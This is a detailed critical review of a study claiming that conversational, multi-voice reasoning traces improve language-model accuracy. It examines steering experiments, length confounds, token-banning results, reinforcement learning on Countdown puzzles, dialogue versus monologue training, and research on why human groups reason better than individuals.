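The negative steering results raise a doubt about whether conflict and perspective shifts drive accuracy. Steering away from surprise (negative) removed more conflict than steering toward it (positive) added, and removed nearly as many perspective shifts as positive steering added. If those behaviours drove accuracy, the loss and the gain should have been similar in size, but accuracy fell by 3.3 points with negative steering and rose by 27.7 with positive steering. Part of the explanation may be that some puzzles are easy enough to solve in any style, which would limit how far accuracy could fall. Verification, questions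 and reconciliation follow accuracy more closely, since positive steering added far more of each than negative steering removed.

### One puzzle with and without steering

Kim and colleagues print the model's attempts to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, the trace is about 120 words long. In it, the model subtracts 46 from 77, divides 54 by 2.5, multiplies 52 by 1.5 and subtracts 3. The trace ends with a claim of success, but the resulting equation comes to 127.6 and uses three numbers that were not in the puzzle.

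With steering at +10, the trace begins "Okay, so I have this problem" and runs to more than 600 words as printed, although the authors have cut a stretch of "extensive exploration" from the middle. It adds the numbers up, tries differences between pairs, considers division and keeps starting again with "Wait" or "Another idea". Eventually it puts together 46 + 54 = 100 and 52 − 77 = −25, which gives

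(46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75.

It then checks the sum and confirms that it has used each number once.

The steered trace has the form of a conversation, but it also contains many more attempts. Both halves of the solution appear long before they are combined. The sum 46 + 54 = 100 is near the start, and 52 − 77 comes up later, with the comment that it is negative, "which might not help". The reasoning in between is not especially good, and includes the false claim that 46 × 52 is bigger than 46 × 54. The trace reached the answer by continuing until a useful combination turned up, and a monologue that kept going could have done that too. It ends with "Yes, that's it!" and "Perfect!", the sort of positive remarks that follow a right answer.

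### Whether the gain comes from length

The "Societies of Thought" study adjusted for length when measuring how steering changed the conversational behaviours and the variety of active features, but it reports no such adjustment for the gain in accuracy. Longer reasoning could therefore explain the gain instead, in the experiment that matters most for the study's causal claim.

On Countdown this is a serious gap, because the task rewards repeated attempts. If each unsteered attempt had an independent 27.1% chance of success, three attempts would include a right answer with probability

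1 − 0.729³ ≈ 0.61,

which is higher than the steered model's 54.8%. Real attempts are not independent, since failures cluster on the harder puzzles, so 61% is too generous. Still, a model can recognise a right answer by doing the sum, and a trace several times as long gives it room for several attempts.

Adding length to a regression would help only partly, because steering changes the length. A better control, which Kim and colleagues did not run, would give the unsteered model the same number of tokens, for instance by letting it start over until it had used them up, and then compare the scores.

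They did fit another path model, which splits the effect of steering into 0.066 through the cognitive behaviours and 0.228 directly. They interpret the direct part as conversation "enabling more effective exploration of the solution space". But, as in the first path model, the direct part is whatever effect of steering does not go through the four behaviours in the model, which would include any effect of extra length.

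The steering may also have switched the model from one habitual style of answering to another. The unsteered trace looks like an ordinary short answer with steps, while the steered one looks like the long reasoning that the model had learned from DeepSeek-R1. If the added direction mainly switched on this learned style, the experiment compares long reasoning with short reasoning, and the conversational tone is only one of the differences between them.

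### What the comparison features show

To check that the effect was specific to conversation, "Societies of Thought" also compared steering with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features did better by 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8).

This rules out the simplest objection, that any push to the activations would have done the same. But it is weaker evidence for conversation than it looks, because only the conversational features had to be active near the start of sentences. They also needed an above-average share of conversational passages, while non-conversational features needed only a below-average share. Features that act at the start of a sentence may help a model begin a new step ("So", "Next", "Now try"), which could be useful in any style of writing. Choosing non-conversational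 features that also act at the start of sentences would have tested this.

The 4-point difference is small compared with the gain of nearly 28 points from feature 30939, so most of that gain seems to come from something particular to this feature. Surprise and the habit of stopping to re-examine what one has just written are both reasonable candidates.

The feature may also be mislabelled. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning text than on other text, and none passed all the tests. Inserting a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the features, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning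 passages that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

Their theoretical explanation is that sparse autoencoders favour simple cues. They treat the activation behind a piece of reasoning as the sum of a steady cue, such as the word "wait", and a component that varies with the phrasing and order of the steps:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue, and g is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions. The penalty for using many features, of strength λ, hardly affects a strong cue but removes most of the spread-out part. The share of that part's energy that survives is at most

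√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / 2b.

With λ/b = 0.4 and 100 directions, u is 2 and the share is about 5%. With 400 directions, u is 4 and the share is almost zero. This result holds for an idealised autoencoder and is meant to motivate the tests, so it doesn't prove anything about feature 30939.

It does show how a feature can track the word "Oh!" without representing the reconsideration that often follows. Ma and colleagues point out that steering such a feature can make the cue more frequent and change the style of the text after it. In their own small study, steering barely changed benchmark scores. But adding feature 30939 clearly improves performance on Countdown, whatever the feature represents.

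### Making models think for longer

Researchers can test the effect of length directly by stopping a model from finishing its reasoning. In budget forcing, they suppress the marker that ends the reasoning and append "Wait", so the model continues. This adds length and a conversational cue together. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a model called s1-32B became more accurate as this method gave it more time, and treats the added word as a way to encourage exploration.

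Other results are less favourable. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) applied the method to models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same family as the steered model. With more forced restarts, the average trace grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens and accuracy fell steadily. The suggested reason is that these models already check their own work, so an outside prompt makes them doubt a sound intermediate result. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), budget forcing barely changed the performance of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could make a 70-billion-parameter one worse. *Budget Internalization* (2026) appended "Wait" to the traces of a small Qwen model trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The model used more tokens without recovering the usual benefit of longer reasoning.

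Longer reasoning may improve answers at first and then make them worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that prompting models to "Wait & think" improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it. It attributes much of the early gain to greater variety among the answers. Using the same computation for several separate attempts and taking a majority vote improved accuracy more reliably. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that R1-32B's accuracy fell from 53.8% when the model was forced to produce traces of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 48.2% at 12,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when traces were naturally long, but this is weaker evidence that length caused the decline, because models also tend to write more on problems they find hard.

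These findings support Kim and colleagues in one respect, because if length alone produced accuracy, forcing a model to continue should improve its answers much more dependably than it does. But the same experiments also count against conversational markers as a cause, since the word used to make the model continue, "Wait", is about as clear a conversational marker as there is.

Neither conclusion applies easily to the steered model. Budget forcing usually extends traces that already run to thousands of tokens, whereas the unsteered Countdown example stopped after 120 words. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest mathematics problems and 7,500 for the hardest. A model that stops far short of these lengths may well benefit from a longer trace, even if one that has already used 17,000 tokens does not.

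### Taking the words away

If conversational wording improves answers, removing it should make them worse. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran QwQ-32B on a set of competition problems 32 times and listed the seventeen words that most often marked a reconsideration, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "maybe", "check" and "oh". They then set the scores of these words so low during generation that a model would almost never choose them. They compared this with prompting the model to skip its reasoning altogether.

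QwQ-32B is one of the two reasoning models that Kim and colleagues studied. Its results on three sets of problems from American mathematics competitions, with the average number of tokens in brackets, were:

| Problems | Unrestricted | Words banned | Prompted to skip reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 91.25% (7,542) | 95.50% (5,267) | 72.50% (4,265) |
| AIME 2024 | 73.33% (14,142) | 71.33% (11,907) | 46.67% (7,980) |
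| AIME 2025 | 66.67% (15,240) | 68.00% (10,548) | 40.00% (8,167) |

Each AIME set has 30 problems and the researchers ran each five times, so the first two columns differ by three answers out of 150 in one case and two in the other. Skipping the reasoning lowers accuracy far more. QwQ-32B's accuracy therefore seems to depend on reasoning, but not on the words that make the reasoning sound like someone arguing.

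*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reported much the same result with a milder penalty on a similar set of words. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems hardly changed at any level of difficulty, and responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter. However, Wang and colleagues found that the ban slightly lowered scores on graduate-level science questions, and one model that reasons about images dropped from 34.75% to 27.50% on a visual benchmark.

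These results are hard to square with the view that surprise words help by themselves. They conflict less with the broader claim about societies of thought, because a model's reasoning can contain objections without the word "but". In one example, the restricted model still rejected an invalid solution to an equation. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ban removes needless reconsideration and leaves the useful kind. Testing whether it also removes the conversation would require running Kim and colleagues' judge on the restricted traces. If the judge found far fewer questions and conflicts while accuracy stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the claim that conversational reasoning causes better answers.

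### Skills the model already had

Steering experiments by other groups suggest that feature 30939 may be acting on particular habits of reasoning. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for several such habits in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, including backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an idea on an example. Adding a direction made the habit more frequent on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the habit rarer.

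Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in the same distilled Llama model that Kim and colleagues steered. They calculated a direction for backtracking by averaging the model's activations at positions associated with it and subtracting the average over all comparable positions. They concluded that training a model to reason repurposes representations the base model already had.

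Researchers could use this work to separate surprise from backtracking fairly simply. They could measure how closely the direction of feature 30939 matches the backtracking direction, then steer with each direction after removing the part it shares with the other. If steering toward surprise without backtracking still doubled accuracy, the case for a conversational effect would be much stronger. Kim and colleagues report no such comparison.

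*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), by the same group as the first steering study, tests what training adds to the base model's existing abilities. It uses a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. At each point, a classifier taken from the reasoning model selects what the base model should do, such as check a result or change approach, and the researchers add the matching direction to the base model's activations. If the hybrid performs like the reasoning model, training has mostly taught the model when to use skills it already had.

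On this account, a good trace looks like a conversation because the model uses different skills at different moments. A check after a calculation reads like a reply, and a change of plan after a failed check reads like a disagreement. The timing of these shifts is what matters, yet steering with feature 30939 helped even though it adds the same direction at every token. Possibly the unsteered model reconsidered so rarely on Countdown that prompting it to do so at any moment was an improvement. That would also fit the budget forcing results, where the models already reconsidered often and further prompting tended to hurt.

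### Whether the words reflect the calculation

So far, the trace has been treated as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if the steps it states are the ones that produced the answer. An unfaithful trace can still be useful. For example, writing it may give the model more steps of calculation, even if the words misdescribe what those steps do.

The two attempts at making 75 give some reason for caution. The unsteered trace ends with the claim that its approach uses each number exactly once, but its equation contains 2.5, 1.5 and 3, so the claim did not come from checking the equation. The steered trace includes a similar claim, which happens to be true. Since a model can write that it has verified something without doing so, a judge that counts verifications from the text will sometimes count ones that never took place.

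Steering could have raised the score in two ways. The added direction changes the text the model generates, and that text becomes input for what it generates next. The direction also changes the activations at every step, including those that produce the answer. Only the first effect supports the claim that a conversational trace leads to better answers.

Rewriting the steered traces would help to separate these possibilities. A researcher could remove the questions, surprise and objections from a trace, keep every sum in its original order, and have the unsteered model answer from the result. Another version would replace the whole trace with meaningless filler of the same length. If the model did well even with filler, the extra computation would explain the gain. If it failed with filler but succeeded with the bare sums, the gain would come from the arithmetic rather than the conversational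 form. The results would support a society of thought only if removing the conversational style clearly made the answers worse. That seems unlikely on a puzzle like the one for 75 once the trace has found the solution, so the more informative test would cut the traces off earlier and see which style leads to better next steps.

More general evidence about reasoning traces has not settled the matter. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts a report by Apple researchers that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions with gold-medal performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an OpenAI model's solution of a famous open problem in May 2026. Those successes show that reasoning models can solve very hard problems, but not that they solve them in the way the traces describe.

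The question is becoming harder to study from text alone because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. In those cases, a written conversation cannot have produced the answer. A process with a similar structure might still occur in the model's activations, but a judge that reads traces could not count it.

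## What reinforcement learning and dialogue examples show

Steering changes a model that has already learned to reason, but Kim and colleagues also ran two experiments on small models that were still learning. In the first, they rewarded a model for right answers to Countdown puzzles and tracked whether its traces became more conversational. In the second, they first trained some models on worked examples written as dialogues and others on examples written as monologues, then compared how fast the models learned afterward.

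The dialogue examples gave models a faster start. But the benefit may well come from the corrections in the dialogues, because an earlier study found a similar effect using examples with only one voice.

### Rewarding only right answers

The first experiment used Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters. Each attempt at a puzzle earned the reward

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

where accuracy and format are each 0 or 1. Format is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and a single final equation between the required markers. A right answer in the right form therefore earns 1 and a wrong answer in the right form earns 0.1. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the reasoning sounds like a conversation.

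Training ran for 250 steps. At each step the model made four attempts at each of 128 puzzles. Every ten steps the researchers tested the model on 1,024 separate puzzles and used the judge model to count the behaviours in the resulting traces.

Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions with answers became more common first, followed by conflicts and perspective shifts. Perspective shifts declined after about training step 160, and reconciliation stayed low throughout. Of the cognitive behaviours, verification increased most. Backtracking also rose, while subgoal setting and working backwards rose slightly and then declined.

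A reward for accuracy is therefore enough to raise the counts. Kim and colleagues go further, writing that "social reasoning emerges autonomously" through this kind of training. "Emerges" is a strong word, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces some of the time. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues made this point in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They had already trained the same model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same puzzle, with the same algorithm and number of steps, and reached about 60% accuracy. Before any reinforcement learning, the model checked its work and backtracked fairly often.

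Kim and colleagues also noticed that late in training the model stopped writing explicit checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried one sum after another until it found the answer. The decline in perspective shifts after step 160 may be part of the same change. They say the decline happened because the model could now reach answers with fewer shifts. Either way, a well-trained model seems to need less of this behaviour than a half-trained one.

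### Two personas and an unsolved puzzle

To illustrate how the traces changed, the study prints one from step 40 and one from step 120. At step 40, the model has to make 29 from 53, 12, 64 and 28. It lists ten expressions, several of which use numbers that are not in the puzzle, and settles on 53 − 12 − 3, which is 38. The judge found one voice in this trace. (A solution is 53 + 28 + 12 − 64.)

The step-120 trace is the one whose "we" the study takes as a sign of two personas. The numbers are 3, 56, 66 and 44 and the target is 14. One voice tries sums and a second comments on how the search is going. After eight attempts the second voice concludes that the puzzle "might be impossible with the given numbers", and the printed trace ends without an equation. But the puzzle has a solution:

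44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 44 − 30 = 14.

The eight attempts look varied, but once the brackets are removed only four different sums remain:

| Sum | Correct value | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 66 − 56 + 44 − 3 | 51 | 1 |
| 56 − 66 + 44 + 3 | 37 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 56 + 66 + 44 − 3 | 163 | 3, 5, 7 |
| 56 − 66 + 44 − 3 | 31 | 8 |

The model also makes arithmetic mistakes, such as giving 56 + 66 as 112. More importantly, every attempt uses only addition and subtraction, but the puzzle needs multiplication or division. Since 3 is the only odd number, adding and subtracting gives an odd result whenever 3 is included, and the other three numbers can't make 14 that way either.

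The trace is structured like a working group, with one member proposing and another assessing, but the assessments contain nothing that would help find the answer. The second voice says things like "It seems like we need to rethink our approach" and "We are still not finding a solution". A good critic would have pointed out that the sums were repeating, or that the results were all odd. Kim and colleagues cite "Maybe we can try using negative numbers" as an example of considering alternatives, but the next step is one more subtraction.

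The failed trace would have earned a reward of 0.1 at most, so it is an odd example of a style that training is supposed to favour because it works. Still, one failure does not show that conversational reasoning is useless, and the model was solving more puzzles as training went on.

The trace also raises doubt about what the rising counts measure, because the judge counted one question, one conflict and one verification for each of the eight failed sums. The judge's instructions encourage this overlap. They list "Let's try X...? This gives us Y" as an example of a question and its answer, and a remark that a result is not the target can count as both a disagreement and a check. If the judge labelled other traces the same way, the curves for questions and conflict largely reflect how many sums the model tried and rejected. Verification would then rise together with questions, as it did, because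 the judge was counting the same sentences twice. Reconciliation would stay low because two failed sums leave nothing to reconcile.

The personality profiles are no more reliable here than elsewhere in the study. The main text describes the exploratory persona at step 120 as high in extraversion, but the judge's extraversion scores for the two voices are 1.5 and 2.0 out of 5.

### Dialogues against monologues

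The second experiment is the better test of whether conversation helps, because the researchers chose which models to train on it. They had a larger instruction-tuned model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, write 3,600 dialogues about Countdown problems, with two, three or four speakers. They selected 600 that reached the right answer, using 500 for training and 100 for validation. Each dialogue begins by describing its characters, who then take turns speaking and end with a group answer. The larger model also wrote monologues that reached the right answer for the same 600 problems.

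The researchers trained one version of Qwen-2.5-3B to reproduce each set, going through it five times, and then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning as before. They trained a third version without examples. They repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, a base model of the same size.

| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
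| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

With 1,024 test puzzles, the standard error of the ten-point difference for Qwen is about two points, so an unlucky choice of puzzles cannot explain it. A bigger worry is that reinforcement learning on small models can give different results from one training run to the next, and Kim and colleagues report a single figure for each condition with no measure of that variation. However, the gap appears in two model families, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

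The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the advantage of training on dialogues lasts. According to the main text, the models trained on dialogues "reach higher asymptotic accuracy", meaning that they level off at a higher score, and the Llama model trained on monologues plateaus at around 18%. But the caption of Extended Data Figure 8, which shows these results, says of dialogues and monologues that "both eventually converge". For Llama, both statements could be true only if the monologue model rose from its plateau and closed a gap of more than twenty points in the last hundred steps. For Qwen, another figure's caption says that even the model with no examples eventually catches up with the one trained on dialogues.

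If dialogue examples raise a model's final score, they may give it an ability that it would not otherwise acquire. If they only speed up learning, the model can reach the same score without them, and conversational structure is one convenient starting point among others. The second interpretation is safer, at least for Qwen. In the abstract listed by ICML, Kim and colleagues claim only that dialogue examples accelerate improvement "over base models", and they do not mention the monologues or a higher final accuracy.

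### Speakers or corrections

Kim and colleagues argue that "conversational structure itself" drives the improvement, because both sets of examples cover the same problems and reach the same answers. But the sets differ in more than the number of speakers.

The supplement gives three matching pairs of examples, and the first shows the problem best. The task is to find the smallest possible m + n when the greatest common divisor of m and n is 8 and their least common multiple is 112. Writing m = 8a and n = 8b gives ab = 14, where a and b share no factor. In the dialogue, the first speaker wrongly rejects the pair (2, 7). The second points out that 2 and 7 are coprime, the first admits the oversight, and the pair gives the right answer, 16 + 56 = 72. The monologue considers both possible pairs, (1, 14) and (2, 7), from the start and makes no mistake. Training on the dialogue therefore exposes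 a model to an error being made, noticed and corrected, which the monologue doesn't include.

A short Countdown example in the paper's methods section shows the same contrast. The dialogue includes a result of 20, a reminder that the target is 32, and the line "Wait, let me recalculate". The monologue goes straight to the solution and then checks it, so it shows verification but not recovery from a failed attempt. Because most attempts at Countdown fail, learning to continue after a failure is probably more valuable than learning to verify a solution.

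The instructions given to the larger model make such a difference likely across the whole set. For the dialogues, it was told that the speakers should not be too polite and that "disagreements can be helpful for the reasoning". For the monologues, it was asked only for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and was not asked to question a step or consider a different approach.

Not every dialogue contains a correction. In the other two printed pairs, the speakers count the ways to dress models for a fashion show and follow a series of ball swaps, mostly agreeing and adding the next step. The three printed pairs may not be typical of the training set, since none is a Countdown problem and the methods section describes the dialogues as being about Countdown. If they are typical, either a modest share of corrections is enough to help or taking turns helps by itself. An easy first test would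 be to use the study's own judge to count how often backtracking occurs in both sets.

The dialogue is also longer in all three printed pairs, even without the character descriptions. For Llama, the researchers merged the speakers' turns into a single block of reasoning to make the lengths more comparable. The largest reported gap, 40% against 18%, therefore comes from the version that marked the separate turns less clearly. The two models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one would not expect this result if clearly separated speakers were the important factor.

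The experiment lacks a condition in which a single speaker corrects their own errors. The number problem could read: "The pairs are (1, 14) and (2, 7). I can drop (2, 7), since they are not coprime. Wait, they are." Here one speaker makes and corrects the same error as in the dialogue. If models trained on such monologues learned as fast as those trained on dialogues, multiple speakers would not be needed for that speed. A condition in which several speakers take turns but never correct one another would also be informative.

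### Backtracking without a second speaker

Gandhi and colleagues had come close to running the missing condition almost a year earlier. They set out to explain why, under identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%, although both had started at a similarly low level. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate as verification and backtracking became more common. Llama showed little of either behavior throughout training.

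To test whether these behaviours caused the difference, the researchers trained the models on examples before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to 1,200 puzzles under instructions to use only particular behaviours. One set used only backtracking, three each paired backtracking with one other behaviour (verification, subgoals or working backwards), and a fifth used all four. Each set supplied 1,000 training examples, and none of the instructions called for multiple characters.

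Both models improved substantially after training on any of these sets, and Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while subgoal setting and working backwards declined, much as they later did in Kim and colleagues' first experiment.

Two control sets tested whether extra text was enough. One had empty reasoning, and the other had placeholder tokens matched in length to the examples with all four behaviours. With these sets, Llama reached only 30–35%, about the same as with no examples, and the empty reasoning made Qwen stop using the behaviours it already had. Having room to write therefore does not help a model that has not learned to use it, which is evidence against length as a full explanation. Kim and colleagues' training experiment has no control of this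 kind.

Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on a version of the four-behaviour set in which every solution was incorrect, and surprisingly, it did just as well. This makes sense if the examples teach the model how to search, since the later reward for accuracy can teach it which results to accept. The pattern of reasoning in the examples therefore seems to matter more than whether their answers are correct, and that pattern did not require several speakers.

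The controls in these experiments contained no reasoning, so they can't show whether ordinary step-by-step solutions would have worked too. In a further experiment that addresses this, the researchers searched a collection of mathematical web pages and found that verification and backtracking were rare even there. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from pages that showed the four behaviours and one from pages that showed almost none. Another model rewrote both sets in the same format, with a question, first-person thoughts and an answer. Llama matched Qwen after training on the first set and then on Countdown, but improved little when the second set was used instead.

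Together, the two studies fill three of the four combinations of voices and corrections:

| | Little or no correction | Some correction |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | Kim and colleagues' monologues; Gandhi and colleagues' second set of web pages: slower or limited learning | Gandhi and colleagues' backtracking examples: large gains |
| Several voices | Not tested | Kim and colleagues' dialogues: faster learning |

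In both studies, examples that go back and repair something help more than examples that go straight to the answer, though only one study's examples include a second speaker. The sizes of the gains cannot be compared, because Gandhi and colleagues used twice as many examples, a different model to write them and larger batches, so a second voice might still add something. But the simplest explanation for the dialogue result is that the dialogues taught models to notice and recover from failures, as the single-voice examples had.

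*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) offers similar evidence from ordinary supervised training. It taught small Llama models to produce a special backtracking token, which has no conversational wording, on Countdown. Compared with supervised training without the token, accuracy improved by about 40% for a model with 1 billion parameters and by over 30% for Llama-3.2-3B. The models improved even when the method did not let them backtrack, possibly because learning when to produce the token also taught them to recognise an unpromising position.

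Kim and colleagues could still defend dialogue as a good source of corrections. When they asked a model to write as a group, it produced objections missing from its printed monologues. Dialogue would then be a practical way to write training examples, whether or not the model trained on them needs the characters.

### Other tasks and larger models

Kim and colleagues also tested whether dialogue examples from Countdown, a number puzzle, would speed up learning on a different task, detecting political misinformation. They trained some models on the Countdown dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to train models to label 23,299 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact as true, half true or false. Early in this training, the models that had seen the dialogues improved faster than those that had seen no examples.

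The result of this test suggests that something learned from Countdown examples carries over to a very different task, but it cannot show that conversation was the useful part. The test has no monologue condition, so the gain could come from any well-organised examples. The dialogues also came from a new source, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the models may have benefited from imitating a different and perhaps better teacher.

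All the models in these training experiments are small, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Gandhi and colleagues examined one much larger base model, Llama-3.1-70B, without training it. It showed more of the four behaviours than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but backtracking remained limited, so size alone does not seem to make a model backtrack readily. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) counted the same behaviours in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters after reinforcement learning, but it compared different prompts, so it does not test whether dialogue examples would help at that size. Dialogue examples might give a much smaller advantage to a larger model that already backtracks readily, since Qwen, which backtracked from the start, caught up without any examples.

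## Why arguing groups can reason better than their members

The comparison of dialogues with monologues did not show whether a second speaker adds anything beyond the corrections. In human groups, a second person often adds something more, because people who defend a wrong answer tend to give it up when someone else explains the right one. Kim and colleagues draw on research into this effect when they compare reasoning models with groups. But groups gain most on problems where one member can prove the answer to the others. They do much less well when nobody can prove it, and sometimes do worse than their best member.

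### Reasoning as a tool for argument

People reason poorly in many laboratory tasks. About 40% fail to conclude from "if p then q" and "not q" that p is false. They also look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). Both findings are puzzling if reasoning evolved to help individuals reach true beliefs. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) proposed that the main function of reasoning is social. People reason to persuade others and to judge others' arguments.

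Their case starts from people's heavy dependence on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. Listeners can protect themselves by trusting only reliable speakers and rejecting claims that clash with what they believe, but then they lose information that is surprising and true. An argument solves this problem. The speaker begins with premises the listener already accepts and shows that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. The listener can then accept the conclusion without trusting the speaker.

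If reasoning evolved for this purpose, people should be biased and lazy when they produce arguments but more demanding when they judge other people's. A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for arguments against their own side, and a superficial argument is good enough until somebody challenges it. Listeners have more reason to be careful because a bad argument can mislead them. In a discussion, each person finds reasons for one side and the others reject the weak ones, whereas someone thinking alone has the same bias but nobody to criticize their arguments.

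Several experiments fit this account. In 1979 Petty and Cacioppo gave students arguments for a comprehensive final-year exam. Students who would have to sit the exam responded much more to strong arguments, such as data on graduate admissions, than to weak ones. Other studies suggest that people can find counterarguments but seldom look for them against their own views. People defending their own views rarely anticipated counterarguments, yet nearly all of a group of mock jurors could find some against a verdict they had not chosen.

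Critics can dismiss any theory about the evolution of reasoning as a "just-so story", a plausible tale that no evidence could refute. Mercier and Sperber reply that evidence would count against their theory if people reasoned as well alone as in debate, or showed no bias towards their own side. This is a good answer about how people reason today, but it settles less about how reasoning evolved. Reasoning might have evolved to improve knowledge and work best when people do it together, which would predict much the same results. It might also have evolved for argument and later become useful for private reflection. The comparison with language models can hold in either case, because it depends on how groups and individuals perform.

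However, Mercier and Sperber's theory only partly supports the "Societies of Thought" study. It supports the premise that groups can reason better than individuals, but it casts doubt on the next premise, that individuals gain by simulating a discussion. Mercier and Sperber expect a person who reasons alone to collect support for an existing opinion, even when anticipating a debate. A single network produces a reasoning trace. If raising objections to its own reasoning helps a model, then the model avoids a weakness that the theory attributes to people reasoning alone, and a different theory is needed to explain how.

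### The card problem

The best-known gains from discussion are on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and their visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must choose only the cards they need to turn over to test the rule.

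Most people choose E, often together with 4. The right choice is E and 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 can't break it whatever is on the other side, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.

Moshman and Geil gave this task to students in 1998. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that 70% to 80% solved it when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. Maciejovsky and Budescu found a smaller difference, with 50% solving it in groups and 9% alone.

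Voting could not have produced these results. If each of five people has a 20% chance of being right, the probability that at least three are right is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.06.

A majority vote would therefore do worse than a single person. Suppose instead that anyone who has the solution always convinces the rest, a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins". The group then succeeds whenever at least one member has solved the puzzle, which happens with probability

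1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

If each member had a 10% chance, the figure would be 0.41. The observed success rates are higher than both figures, so some groups probably reached the answer even though no member had it at the start. Mercier and Sperber describe this as common on such problems, where several members are partly right and the group keeps the right parts. On the card task, one person might see that the 7 matters and another that the 4 does not.

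Mercier and Sperber argue that the groups do not simply defer to their cleverest member, because in the transcripts most people changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. General intelligence would also be a poor guide to whom to follow, since its correlation with success on the card task is only 0.33. Greater effort in company seems an unlikely explanation too, since groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would lead one to expect, and paying people does not improve their performance on the task. These arguments are reasonable, though a transcript cannot rule out that a confident tone helped persuade people.

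### Arguments without a confident speaker

Trouche and colleagues tested printed arguments, which removed tone of voice and any other sign of how sure the arguer was. They gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles, including one about a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. After answering, each student read a justification from an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one in 40 cases and switched in 18. Students with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one in 35 cases and never switched.

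A second experiment, with 215 people online, used a harder puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say that it is impossible to tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

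Only 19 participants solved the puzzle with a sound justification, and none of them gave up their answer after reading an argument against it. Of the 166 who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 switched to the right answer after reading one argument for it, and 62 of those 65 could then explain it. People who were more confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to switch. The rate was 42% in the more confident half and 36% in the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

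The researchers also changed the puzzle to ask whether a married person is looking at another married person. The answer to this version cannot be determined, and the old argument for "yes" no longer works. Only one of 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind after reading that argument. This partly answers another criticism of the argumentative theory, that its supporters do not distinguish skill at judging an argument's content from skill at judging its structure. People noticed that the logic was different even though the subject matter was almost the same.

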